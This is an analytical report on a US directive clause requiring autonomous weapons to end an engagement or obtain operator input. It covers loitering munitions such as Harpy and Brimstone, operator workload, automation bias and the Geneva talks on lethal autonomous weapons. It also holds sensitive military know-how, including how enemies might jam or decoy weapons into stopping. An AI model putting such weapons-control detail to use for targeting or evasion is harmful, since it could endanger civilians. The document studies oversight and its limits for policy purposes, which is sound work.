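| Proper engagement | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The detector raises about 59 alarms, of which 49.5 (84%) are needless. If the weapon stops at every alarm, the unit loses one proper attack in 20 but prevents almost all the bad ones, which many commanders might accept. Having the weapon ask its operator instead is more worrying, because an operator who approved every request without looking would be right 84% of the time but would let through every departure the detector had caught.

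The share of needless alarms is high because departures from intent are rare. If 50 of the 1,000 engagements departed from intent, half the alarms would be needless, and if only one did, 98% would be. With the original 10, most alarms would be correct only if the detector mistakenly flagged fewer than about 1% of proper engagements.

Patriot faced a similar imbalance when it had to pick out enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during a month in which allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Patriot mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. But Hawley counts these as two of 11 engagements, or 18% of the times Patriot engaged a target.

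The hypothetical detector may also be more accurate than real ones. Researchers often test whether a program can detect images that belong to none of the categories it has learned, much as the munition might have to detect that an object is not a type of radar it was programmed to identify. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested many combinations of image classifier and detector on 655 such images. When the rate of one of the two kinds of error was held to 5%, the rate of the other was at least 51% for every combination.

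Researchers define this measure in two opposite ways, and 51% would be a poor result for the munition under either. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) fixes the share of abnormal cases caught at 95% and measures the share of normal cases that raise false alarms. At 51%, the detector in the example would raise about 514 alarms, 98% of them false. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) fixes the share of normal cases accepted at 95% and measures the share of abnormal cases that pass as normal. Under this definition, about five of the ten departures would raise no alarm.

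Rozumnyi and colleagues chose unusually difficult pictures of everyday things, so their figures do not apply directly to military sensors. But *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a collection of 3.1 million images, also found that it is hard for existing detectors to keep both errors low. In one test on almonds, the detector with the best average had an error rate of 93.4% on rye flakes. That test had no adversary, whereas an enemy who builds decoys will look for the cases that a detector misses.

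## What it means to terminate an engagement

A weapon that detects it cannot stay within its constraints and gets no further instructions must "terminate the engagement". The directive does not define this phrase or specify what the weapon should do next. A gun can stop firing, but a munition in the air has to come down somewhere, usually with a live warhead.

### Ways to stop at each stage

The radar-hunting munition in the worked example has fewer ways to stop as its attack proceeds.

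| Stage | Ways to stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| On the launcher | Stay there | A munition the unit can use later |
| Flying to the box or circling over it | Turn back, divert, ditch in a chosen place or self-destruct | An armed aircraft, or wreckage |
| Diving at a target | Pull up and circle again, steer towards empty ground or self-destruct | The same, and perhaps an enemy who has noticed the attack |
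| The last second or two | Self-destruct, if the mechanism is fast enough | Fragments falling close to the target |
| After detonation | None | The damage |

For this munition, only the dive is an engagement in the strict sense. Patriot's crew and computer choose a target before launch, so holding fire can terminate an engagement. A gun can stop partway through a burst, but rounds already in the air will keep going.

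The point after which stopping is useless depends partly on what is near the target. Suppose the munition can turn at 3 g, or about 29 metres per second squared. A turn at acceleration *a*, begun *t* seconds before impact, shifts the point of impact by roughly ½*at*². That is about 130 metres if the turn begins three seconds before impact, 60 metres at two seconds and 15 metres at one. A shift of 15 metres might be enough to spare a building across the road, but not a bus parked beside the radar. A real munition would shift its point of impact by less, because it needs time to begin turning.

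These invented figures are consistent with what is known of real weapons. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, found that operators supervising loitering munitions can abort an attack until a few seconds before impact. They can then order the munition to self-destruct, resume circling or, with some models, return to base.

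### Termination, human override and switching off

Under the directive's definition, the operators of an operator-supervised weapon such as the Phalanx can "intervene and terminate engagements", including when the weapon fails. This is a human override, which differs from termination under the clause because a person decides to end the engagement. A munition that pulls up because its clock has reached 40 minutes has terminated the engagement itself. If an operator instead sees a bus on the video feed and presses "abort", that is an override, and the munition's software may have had no reason to stop.

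An operator override can correct some of the confident errors that software misses, while automatic termination still works when the radio link is down. A weapon may have only one of these safeguards. The original Harpy drone, for example, can break off an attack by itself but attacks without supervision.

The Royal Air Force's experience with Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, suggests that armed forces want missiles that can operate on their own but that a person can also control after launch. Early Brimstones searched for targets and could destroy themselves, but the crew could not recall them. In May 2008, according to the trade website Army Technology, the air force urgently requested an upgrade to give a person control after launch and reduce the risk of collateral damage. The later version lets an operator guide the missile with a laser. The *BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) from MBDA,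 the manufacturer, still lists a mode in which the missile needs no guidance after launch.

SIPRI reports that the US Air Force was also reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. Such objections, along with cost and technical problems, contributed to the cancellation of several autonomous loitering munitions.

Terminating an engagement is also different from switching a system off. The directive separately requires clear procedures for operators to "activate and deactivate system functions". Switching off a launcher prevents further shots but does not affect a self-guided missile already in flight. Cutting power to a diving munition could be worse, because it would keep falling towards the target with nothing to steer it away. A munition can terminate an engagement while staying on, for example by abandoning one radar and resuming its search for another.

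### What Harpy, Brimstone and other weapons do

The Harpy drone is the clearest documented example of a weapon ending its own attack. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, found that it can abort if its target shuts down. If the enemy switches the radar off during the dive, the drone stops the attack and resumes circling. This closely resembles the clause because the weapon, unable to complete the attack, ends it without an order.

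The evidence for this is the manufacturer's description, which Watts and Bode took from the website of Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). They caution that they have not observed tests of any of these weapons. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, describes the drone as "fully autonomous" but does not mention the abort function or what happens if the drone never finds a radar.

A Harpy can work as designed and still find no target. IAI advertises that users can launch it without knowing where the target is. SIPRI found that most loitering munitions cannot be recovered and will destroy themselves if they find no relevant target, but this general finding does not establish what the original Harpy does.

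Operators can program a newer model, the Harpy NG, to attack a secondary target or ditch in a designated area if it cannot find its assigned target, according to Watts and Bode. SIPRI also describes the switch to secondary targets, but both cite the same 2016 article from the Israeli news site Ynet, so they are not independent confirmation. Attacking a secondary target begins a new engagement, so it does not count as termination. The new engagement complies with the clause only if it too stays within the limits the commander and operator intended.

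Brimstone is better documented, by the air force that used it. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by a squadron leader, listed the distances at which the missile starts searching, stops searching and self-destructs. Delaying the search lets the missile fly safely over friendly troops, according to Army Technology. Users can also program it to accept targets only within a specified area, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls a "kill box".

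Brimstone stops searching outside its set area and later destroys itself, so it does not have to judge whether a tank just beyond the boundary is worth hitting. This comes close to what the clause requires for geographic limits. Mulholland reported that the air force fired 22 missiles in trials in 2005 and 21 hit. That is good evidence that Brimstone can find targets, but it does not show how reliably the missile destroys itself when there are none.

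The Naval Strike Missile, a Norwegian anti-ship weapon, self-destructs if it cannot find its intended target. Its manufacturer, Kongsberg, describes this as a built-in safety mechanism to avoid collateral damage. The related Joint Strike Missile has a two-way data link through which operators can abort the mission or choose a new target in flight, according to the trade website Airforce Technology.

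Most of these mechanisms stop a weapon that has found no target, which is easier than stopping an attack that has already begun. A missile that reaches the end of its search area only has to measure how far it has flown. If a bus arrives during a dive, the weapon must detect the bus, determine that the attack is no longer acceptable, and still have time to turn away. Of the automatic mechanisms described here, only the Harpy's abort function operates during an attack, and it needs only to detect that a signal has disappeared.

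### When stopping is dangerous

Ending an engagement reduces the force used, but whether it is the safe choice depends on the weapon's task. It is often safe for a munition over an enemy's radars, although a radar that survives may help shoot down the aircraft the munition was meant to protect. When a weapon is defending people against incoming missiles, stopping lets the missiles through.

The problem is worst in active protection systems, which detect rockets and missiles approaching a vehicle and destroy them just before they arrive. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. A system with a reaction time of half a millisecond could stop one launched from within 10 metres. No operator can approve or supervise an interception that fast. The crew can override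 the system or shut it down if something goes wrong, but in practice this only affects later interceptions.

Suppose such a system must attack only missiles, and its radar cannot distinguish an approaching missile from a large bird. If the designers treat this doubt as inability, the clause requires the system to hold fire or ask the operator. Asking takes too long, so the system would hold fire, and if the object is a missile, the crew may die. But if the system fires and the object is a bird, the explosion may injure soldiers walking beside the vehicle.

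The Patriot accidents are a reason not to have defensive weapons fire whenever a target's identity is in doubt. The battery's soldiers had to decide before they could know whether the object was an aircraft or a missile. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado's crew, but it could have killed the soldiers if the object had been a missile.

Commanders can reduce the problem by setting constraints in advance. A ship's captain might keep friendly aircraft out of an area, then order a gun to fire at any object approaching through it above a certain speed. The gun would then need to measure only speed and direction, and would have to stop in fewer situations. But broad criteria like these and those in the Tornado case are safe only while friendly aircraft stay out of the area.

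Trophy, an Israeli active protection system, reportedly shuts down if it is on an uncrewed vehicle and loses contact with the remote operator. SIPRI attributes this to a report of a 2016 expert meeting and treats it as tentative. The design would make sense if the operator's supervision protects people near the vehicle, since a missile that gets through would destroy equipment rather than kill a crew. On a crewed tank, shutting down when the radio fails could get the crew killed, so the safer response to lost contact can depend on the vehicle.

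### Stops that an enemy provokes

If the report about Trophy is correct, an enemy could also exploit the shutdown by jamming the radio link before firing at the vehicle. Any rule that makes a weapon stop under known conditions gives opponents a reason to create those conditions.

An enemy could try to make the radar-hunting munition stop its attack in several ways. Jamming satellite navigation could leave the munition unable to confirm that it is inside its permitted area. Transmitters that imitate a weather radar could make real targets harder to identify. Decoys more often draw an attack onto something worthless, but they can also cause a stop if the munition must identify its target with high confidence before it dives. An enemy might also park buses full of civilians beside its radars. Using civilians as shields is illegal, but a munition that detected the buses might still have to stop.

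The Harpy's abort function gives a radar crew an even simpler method, which is to turn the radar off. However, the radar cannot direct missiles at aircraft while it is off. The Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours, according to Watts and Bode, and it returns to circling after an aborted dive. The crew therefore gains little unless it can use the radar in short bursts. IAI has developed a smaller version, the Mini Harpy, to attack targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time.

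The munition in the worked example is more vulnerable because it has only 40 minutes. An enemy that switches off the radar at minute 38 needs to wait only two minutes for the munition's time to run out. A longer search would help, but it might put the munition in the way of friendly aircraft.

Engineers can also make it harder for an enemy to trigger a stop. Brimstone, for example, has an inertial navigation system, which calculates position from the missile's own movements. Jamming satellite signals does not affect such a system, although its errors grow with time. A munition with both satellite and inertial navigation could continue under jamming until the estimated error became too large to ensure that it stayed inside the box. Allowing a larger error would make jamming less useful to the enemy but increase the chance of an attack outside the box.

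### What the directive leaves undecided

The directive's definition of failure includes an inability "to perform as intended", so a munition that abandons a proper attack because of jamming has failed, even if it harms nobody. The requirement that weapons work as anticipated despite enemy countermeasures should also cover enemy attempts to make them stop.

The same definition calls for fewer unintended engagements "while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon that avoids mistakes by "never engaging targets" does not meet it. The definition does not specify how many proper attacks a commander should give up to prevent one improper attack, which depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

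The definition also treats wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire differently. Shooting down a friendly aircraft counts directly, as an unintended engagement. The directive uses that term for force that US commanders or operators did not intend, so it does not cover an enemy missile that gets through because a defensive weapon held its fire. Deaths from that missile matter under the definition only insofar as protecting those people was one of the mission's objectives.

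This passage is also difficult to use in interpreting the clause because it explains "minimizing the probability and consequences of failure", a phrase from the separate requirement that weapons be robust. The clause itself does not mention acceptable levels or mission objectives. A weapon that cannot stay within its constraints "will" terminate the engagement or obtain operator input, with no exception for cases in which stopping would be more dangerous. The drafters probably expected commanders to allow for those cases when setting the constraints, but the directive contains no explicit instruction to do so.

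### The minimal risk condition in automated driving

Standards for automated cars deal more directly with what should happen after a system abandons its task. In its standard J3016, the engineering association SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not continue its trip. The car might reach this state by stopping in its lane, leaving traffic or driving back to its depot.

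The best choice depends on the situation. Stopping immediately may be reasonable on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway or a railway crossing. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is normally sensible after a collision, but here it made her injuries worse.

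Weapons designers could borrow the idea of specifying a final state for each situation, rather than only requiring that the engagement end. The Harpy NG's designated ditching area is a simple example. The idea could also apply to software agents, since stopping halfway through a task can leave a database in a worse state than before. But weapons are harder to bring to a safe state than cars, because a munition cannot stop in mid-air, and if a defensive gun stops firing, the incoming missile keeps coming.

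The weapon must also be able to reach the final state using the systems that still work. If the munition stops because jamming has left it unable to determine its position, it may be unable to find its ditching area. It could climb and self-destruct instead, but it could not determine whether the fragments would land on open ground or on the village beyond the eastern edge.

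## What it means to obtain operator input

At minute 38, the munition in the worked example can send its operator a question about the possible radar instead of abandoning the attack. It must then "obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The Department of Defense does not define "input", but the wording implies that a question must reach a person who operates the weapon, an answer must return before the attack continues, and the weapon must act on the answer. Other parts of the directive imply that the operator must also understand the question and have the authority to answer it.

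### What counts as an answer

The word "additional" seems to exclude instructions given before launch. If the operator programs the munition to attack whenever a target is uncertain and the operator doesn't reply, that instruction is part of the original input. The unit could achieve a similar effect with a looser constraint, such as allowing attacks on anything the software scores above 60% as an air-defence radar. This would be more open, because the commander and the testers could see how many mistakes they were accepting.

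An automatic receipt from the operator's console is not operator input. Neither is a "continue" command forged by an enemy who has broken into the radio link, so the directive's cybersecurity and anti-tampering requirements also support the clause.

The clause does not limit what an operator may approve. Suppose the munition can't hit the radar before minute 40 and the operator replies "continue". The munition has obtained input, so under the clause's wording it may attack. But if the commander chose that limit because friendly aircraft arrive at minute 40, the operator may not have the authority to extend it. Paragraph 1.2.b of the directive covers this by requiring the people who operate weapons to follow the rules of engagement and the law of war. An operator without that authority would have to get the commander's decision first, which takes more time.

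The weapon must also respond to the operator's answer as the operator meant it. In Hawley's account, a Patriot battery failed to do this when it fired after an order meant only to prepare the launchers.

### Silence and lost links

Some designs treat silence as approval. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested simulated drones with a mode that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Under the clause, such a drone could not rely on silence once it was unable to keep within its constraints, because an operator who has not replied has given no input.

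The drone cannot distinguish an operator who watches the screen and does not object from one who is busy with another drone, has left the room or never received the message. The operator who is watching may have made a judgment, as a defender of this design could argue.

As long as a drone can keep within its constraints, the clause does not require further input, and firing unless someone objects may be acceptable. After 30 seconds of silence from the operator, the same drone might therefore fire in an ordinary engagement but hold fire in a doubtful one. Operators could easily confuse the two, so the display would have to clearly show what will happen if they do nothing.

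If the munition cannot keep within its constraints and its radio link fails, it cannot obtain input, so the clause permits only termination. While it is circling, it can still keep trying to reach the operator until too little time remains for an attack. During a dive, however, waiting for input would mean continuing the attack, so the munition must pull up or otherwise end it. Losing the link does not by itself trigger the clause, and the 2012 rule on lost communications is no longer in force.

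Short interruptions in communication are common even in exercises. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a 2021 trial in which robots periodically lost contact because the network needed a clear line of sight to its base station. After such an interruption, the operator's answer may arrive too late to reflect the current situation. If the operator approves an attack using a picture that is 40 seconds old, a bus may since have stopped beside the radar. The clause doesn't specify how recent the operator's information must be. Designers could give each question an expiry time and have the weapon ignore any later answer.

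### What the operator needs to see

Paragraph 1.2.a.(3) of the directive sets requirements for the human-machine interface, the screens and controls through which an operator and a weapon exchange information. The stated purpose of these requirements is to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they need to take and which the system will take. It must also give "transparent feedback on system status".

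A message reading "Confirm attack?" would meet these requirements poorly. A better one would tell the operator that the object scores 60% as an air-defence radar, that its signal also fits a weather radar, that it is 80 metres inside the eastern edge of the box, and that the munition will abandon the attack unless an answer arrives within 90 seconds. It would also show the camera image, so the operator could check the classification instead of relying on the score.

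The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and must make sure operators understand the limits of a system's autonomy. These rules make it more likely that an operator can give a useful answer, but the directive sets no minimum time for considering a question and no maximum number of weapons per operator.

### How many questions one person can answer

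Suppose one operator supervises 12 munitions, and each sends a request for input every six minutes. The operator then receives an average of two requests a minute. If each request takes 45 seconds to answer, every minute brings 90 seconds of work, so the backlog keeps growing.

With four munitions, the load is 50%, which sounds manageable. But if questions arrive at random and some answers take longer than others, queues still form. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the average time from question to answer is the average answering time divided by the share of time the operator is free:

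45 seconds ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 90 seconds

Half of this is time spent waiting for the operator to finish with other munitions.

The munition over the box has two minutes left, so if its dive takes 30 seconds, the answer must arrive within 90 seconds. In this model, 37% of answers would take longer, and the munition would have to abandon those attacks even if the operator would have approved them. The model assumes that munitions keep sending requests while earlier ones are pending. If each munition instead waits for an answer before sending another request, the average response time with four munitions falls to about 63 seconds and the share of late answers to 24%. With 12 munitions under the same rule, the average is about three and a half minutes. Even an operator supervising one munition would answer too late about 14% of the time, because some answers take much longer than the average.

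The operator could answer the most urgent request first, which would get a faster reply to the munition at minute 38 but delay replies to the others. It would be better for the unit to program the munition to request a decision at minute 35 on whether a late attack would be acceptable, so that the operator has time to consult the commander.

### Experiments with several vehicles

*FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for controlling drones, describes "fan-out" as a common estimate of how many drones one person can control. Cummings and Mitchell start from a version that divides the time a vehicle can be left alone by the time a person needs to deal with it, then adds one. If each munition can work alone for six minutes and then needs 45 seconds of attention, the estimate is 360 ÷ 45 + 1 = 9 munitions per person.

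Cummings and Mitchell argued that this estimate is too high because it leaves out the time vehicles spend waiting for attention. If each munition also waits 45 seconds, the estimate becomes 360 ÷ 90 + 1 = 5.

They measured such delays in an experiment with 12 people, nine of whom were military officers or in officer training. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences and had to adjust the plan when conditions changed. Once operators turned to a drone, they took 81.5 seconds on average to deal with its problem. When several drones needed help at the same time, the next one waited another 35 seconds. Together these delays total almost two minutes, which would leave the munition in the worked example no time to dive.

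These figures do not apply directly to a real munition, because replanning a route is harder than answering a yes-or-no question and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. But the longest delays, averaging 263.7 seconds, came from problems that the operator had not noticed. A request for input from the weapon should shorten this delay by drawing attention to the problem, although an operator can still overlook one message among many.

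When Cummings and Mitchell included all the delays, their estimates of how many drones one person could control fell by between 36% and 67%. The estimates fell least in the mode that fired unless the operator objected. This suggests that automation can reduce the workload without removing the problem, but only three people used each version of the display.

A much larger exercise seems to support the opposite conclusion. Adams and colleagues studied two trained commanders who took turns using a virtual-reality headset to control a swarm of about 100 small ground robots and drones. The exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, as part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The researchers estimated the commanders' workload from measurements such as speech and physical activity, and only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates indicated overload.

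This is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but the commanders had a different task from an operator who answers questions about individual attacks. Adams told Oregon State University that the commanders chose a "play" for the robots, as a quarterback does, and did not steer each vehicle. Printed tags stood in for enemies and civilians, and the robots identified them from a table, so the exercise did not test what happens when many robots are unsure what they have found.

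Giving orders to a group could still reduce the number of questions an operator has to answer under the clause. If jamming leaves all 12 munitions without a reliable position, one order to turn back can resolve every case. But if the munitions have found 12 different objects that may be radars, one "continue" for the whole group would not identify which objects are radars.

Armed forces have a strong reason to want fewer operators. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating military and engineering work, cites a 2019 DARPA report that each uncrewed military aircraft needed at least one operator. The report also described trials in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, at times without communications or satellite navigation. Such teams would need fewer operators, but they could not obtain operator input while communications were down.

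### Whether the answer adds judgment

An operator may answer in time without contributing any judgment of their own. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the advocacy group ARI, describes a hypothetical naval officer who receives a recommendation to attack a boat, with a confidence score of 94%. She has time to read the score but not to find out what the other 6% represents, and she approves the attack. ARI argues that such an approval could satisfy the directive. It would also satisfy the clause, which requires input but doesn't specify how much thought it must involve.

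Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, makes this more likely. Frequent needless questions, like those from the detector described earlier, could strengthen that tendency.

The largest experiment on the subject in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a partly hidden picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as well tested.

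People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with some knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more careful. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, little better than guessing, so many had reason to accept help. The results show that background affects how people use advice, but they do not provide an error rate for trained weapon operators.

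Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that these rates were 8.3% and 18.2% when the advice was wrong.

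An 8.3% rate would matter if a weapon often requested operator input, and the rate in real operations may be higher. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator would probably see the munition's classification together with the request. The cadets also faced no danger and considered only one picture at a time. However, a real operator might have better information and far more practice.

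Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not test what people do when a machine raises no alarm. It therefore provides no evidence on whether operators would notice the confident errors that the clause cannot catch.

People can also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Any decision about when a weapon should obtain operator input therefore has to account for the risk that an operator will override a correct classification and wrongly attack.

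The researchers report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials in the experiment. This probably overstates their distrust, because the number of trials is about what the design would produce if it included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the participant's first answer was already correct and didn't need to change.

### Better displays, training and time

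Officials who defend the clause can reply that good training makes operators' answers more valuable. The West Point results support this to some extent. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the source of advice as well tested, which suggests they paid attention to its reliability. The comparable group of civilians changed their answers about equally often either way.

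However, the cadets differed from the civilians in more than training. They scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the civilians, and more of them had studied science or engineering. They also took the survey three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. The groups' results still differed after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove military education caused the difference.

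Better interfaces could also help. *FleetScape* attributes part of the difficulty of supervising drones to interfaces that scatter information among camera feeds, maps and panels of flight data. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested touch signals, alone or combined with a visual display. Both versions improved awareness of hazards compared with a visual display alone, without increasing workload. However, the researchers measured both outcomes with rating questionnaires, and feeling an alert sooner doesn't ensure that an operator will judge a target correctly.

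More help from the computer can worsen an operator's performance. One version of the display in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. Operators focused so much on improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, and the queues grew. A display for the munition might work better if it showed the camera image first and asked the operator to identify the object before revealing the software's score. This would keep the operator's judgment independent, but it would use some of the 90 seconds available.

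ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive it, and it would not apply to systems that intercept incoming rockets and missiles. ARI bases the figure partly on studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. The drivers needed at least about three seconds to form even a basic understanding of the situation, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds.

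A five-second minimum would prevent instant approvals, but it leaves very little time to compare a radar signal with an image. Steering a car is also a different task from identifying a target. ARI also cites the Patriot attack on the Tornado and says the operator had less than ten seconds, whereas the British inquiry said the crew had about one minute to decide. If the inquiry is right, even a minute was not enough for people who had no information to contradict the computer.

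## Similar rules in other national and international texts

The clause requires the weapon itself to end an engagement or obtain operator input. Most comparable rules elsewhere require only that somebody be able to stop the weapon, so a weapon can satisfy one kind of rule while breaking the other.

### General principles for military AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a non-binding text that the US State Department launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls on states to guard against failures in military AI, for example through the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to respond when a system shows unintended behaviour, for instance by disengaging or deactivating it. NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains nearly the same wording under the name "governability", and the US directive has its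 own version alongside the clause on ending an engagement or obtaining operator input.

These principles require the ability to disengage a system, whereas the clause requires the weapon to end the engagement or obtain operator input. If the munition in the worked example has a working abort command that nobody uses, the unit has met the principle, but the munition may still violate the clause. The principles also take effect later, once a system has shown unintended behaviour. A munition that will hit its target 20 seconds after minute 40 already cannot keep to its time limit, but it may not yet have shown any such behaviour. Neither the declaration nor NATO's strategy specifies who must disengage the system, so an automatic cut-off could also count.

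JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers the ministry's AI in general rather than weapons alone. Its duties fall mainly on the people who develop, buy and use AI, who must manage a system's risks throughout its life. It is therefore closer to the American rules on testing and training than to the clause. British diplomats defended a similar approach at arms-control talks in Geneva in September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, records their argument that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. They warned that concentrating on a single point in a weapon's life could leave out the others.

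### The draft text in Geneva

Those talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Since 2024 its Group of Governmental Experts had been drafting "elements" for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, lists measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control:

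- They should limit the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out autonomously.
- They should ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- They should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

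Because of the "and/or", a weapon with only a human off-switch or only an automatic mechanism would meet the last measure. The draft doesn't specify what should trigger the automatic mechanism. A munition that self-destructs when its battery runs low has such a mechanism, even if it can never break off a dive. The draft has no equivalent of the American duty to obtain operator input before continuing.

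The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued since 2021 for limits on how long, where and on what scale armed forces use autonomous weapons. It told the Geneva session that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It considers the listed measures a mandatory minimum for states, although they set no maximum area or time.

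The ICRC (2026) also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A farmhouse is a military target only while soldiers are using it. One reason for the restriction is that the soldiers may have left by the time a weapon strikes.

The American directive calls limits of this kind "constraints". The Red Cross proposals would require people to set them. The directive's clause also requires the weapon to end the engagement or obtain operator input when it can't stay within them.

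| Text | What sets the duty off | What must happen | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US clause | The weapon cannot complete the engagement within the intended limits | It ends the engagement or obtains operator input | The weapon |
| Political Declaration and NATO | The system shows unintended behaviour | Disengagement or deactivation must be possible | Not specified |
| JSP 936 | The development or use of defence AI | Risk management throughout the system's life | People |
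| ICRC | Any use of an autonomous weapon | Limits on targets, time, area and scale | People |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Any use; no event named for deactivation | The same kinds of limits, and a way to deactivate the weapon | People, the weapon or both |

The experts' description of an autonomous weapon is close to the American one. On 4 September 2026 the group's chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the weapon makes its own choice does not qualify. The radar-hunting munition would therefore count as autonomous under both descriptions. The chair added, in a United Nations transcript, that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. A drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself would probably count even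 if its maker's policy leaves every final decision to an operator.

Delegates kept changing the text until the last night. The chair introduced a revised draft on 3 September and said he had removed a paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. In the United Nations transcript of his explanation, he does not mention removing the measures on limits or deactivation. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

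The following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. The adopted measures may therefore differ from the December wording.

### Which failures each kind of rule catches

If the weapon itself must end an engagement, it can do so even when the radio link is down. A person with the power to deactivate the weapon can correct some of the errors that its software misses.

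A person who can stop the weapon can also respond to changes that have nothing to do with its limits. If the two sides agree a truce at minute 20, the munition can still hit a radar within its permitted area and time. Unless the commander made the absence of a truce one of the constraints, the clause does not apply, and only a person who can reach the munition can call off the attack. Norway's delegate raised this kind of problem in Geneva, arguing that the law of war requires constant care to spare civilians, so a decision made before activation will not always be enough when circumstances change.

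Other delegates stressed how little time people may have. Singapore gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, when a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. Finland said that every weapon has a point after which people can no longer abort an attack, but that the software on board an autonomous weapon can abort at any point. That is a good argument for a duty on the machine, though slightly overstated, because in the last second or two of a dive the munition can at best blow itself up close to the target.

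Neither rule helps when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong judgment and nobody can contact the weapon. Limits set beforehand can still reduce the damage. A cap on the number of engagements is especially useful because the weapon needs only a counter to apply it. A weapon allowed three attacks will stop after three, even if it has misidentified every target.

Norway described a cap on the number of engagements as a practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intent, because the weapon would need new authorisation once it reached the cap. Of all the measures discussed in Geneva, this comes closest to the American duty to obtain operator input, but it applies after a fixed number of attacks whether or not anything seems wrong. The chair's proposal for the September session dropped the explicit reference to the number of engagements. Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross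 asked him to restore it, while Denmark welcomed the deletion.

### Disputes over control, limits and deactivation

A dispute about word order also concerned who should act. The December draft called for "human judgement and control", and the chair proposed changing this to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the older phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. Pakistan replied that "control" without "human" before it encouraged the idea that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the same meeting, urged states to put "human" before both words.

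The new order appears to have prevailed, since Türkiye used it on the last day to describe the text it was ready to accept. A munition that pulls up at minute 40 does control itself in Pakistan's sense. But Pakistan's delegate also observed that people set the area, the duration and the targets. This is equally true under the clause, because the machine only applies limits that a commander chose.

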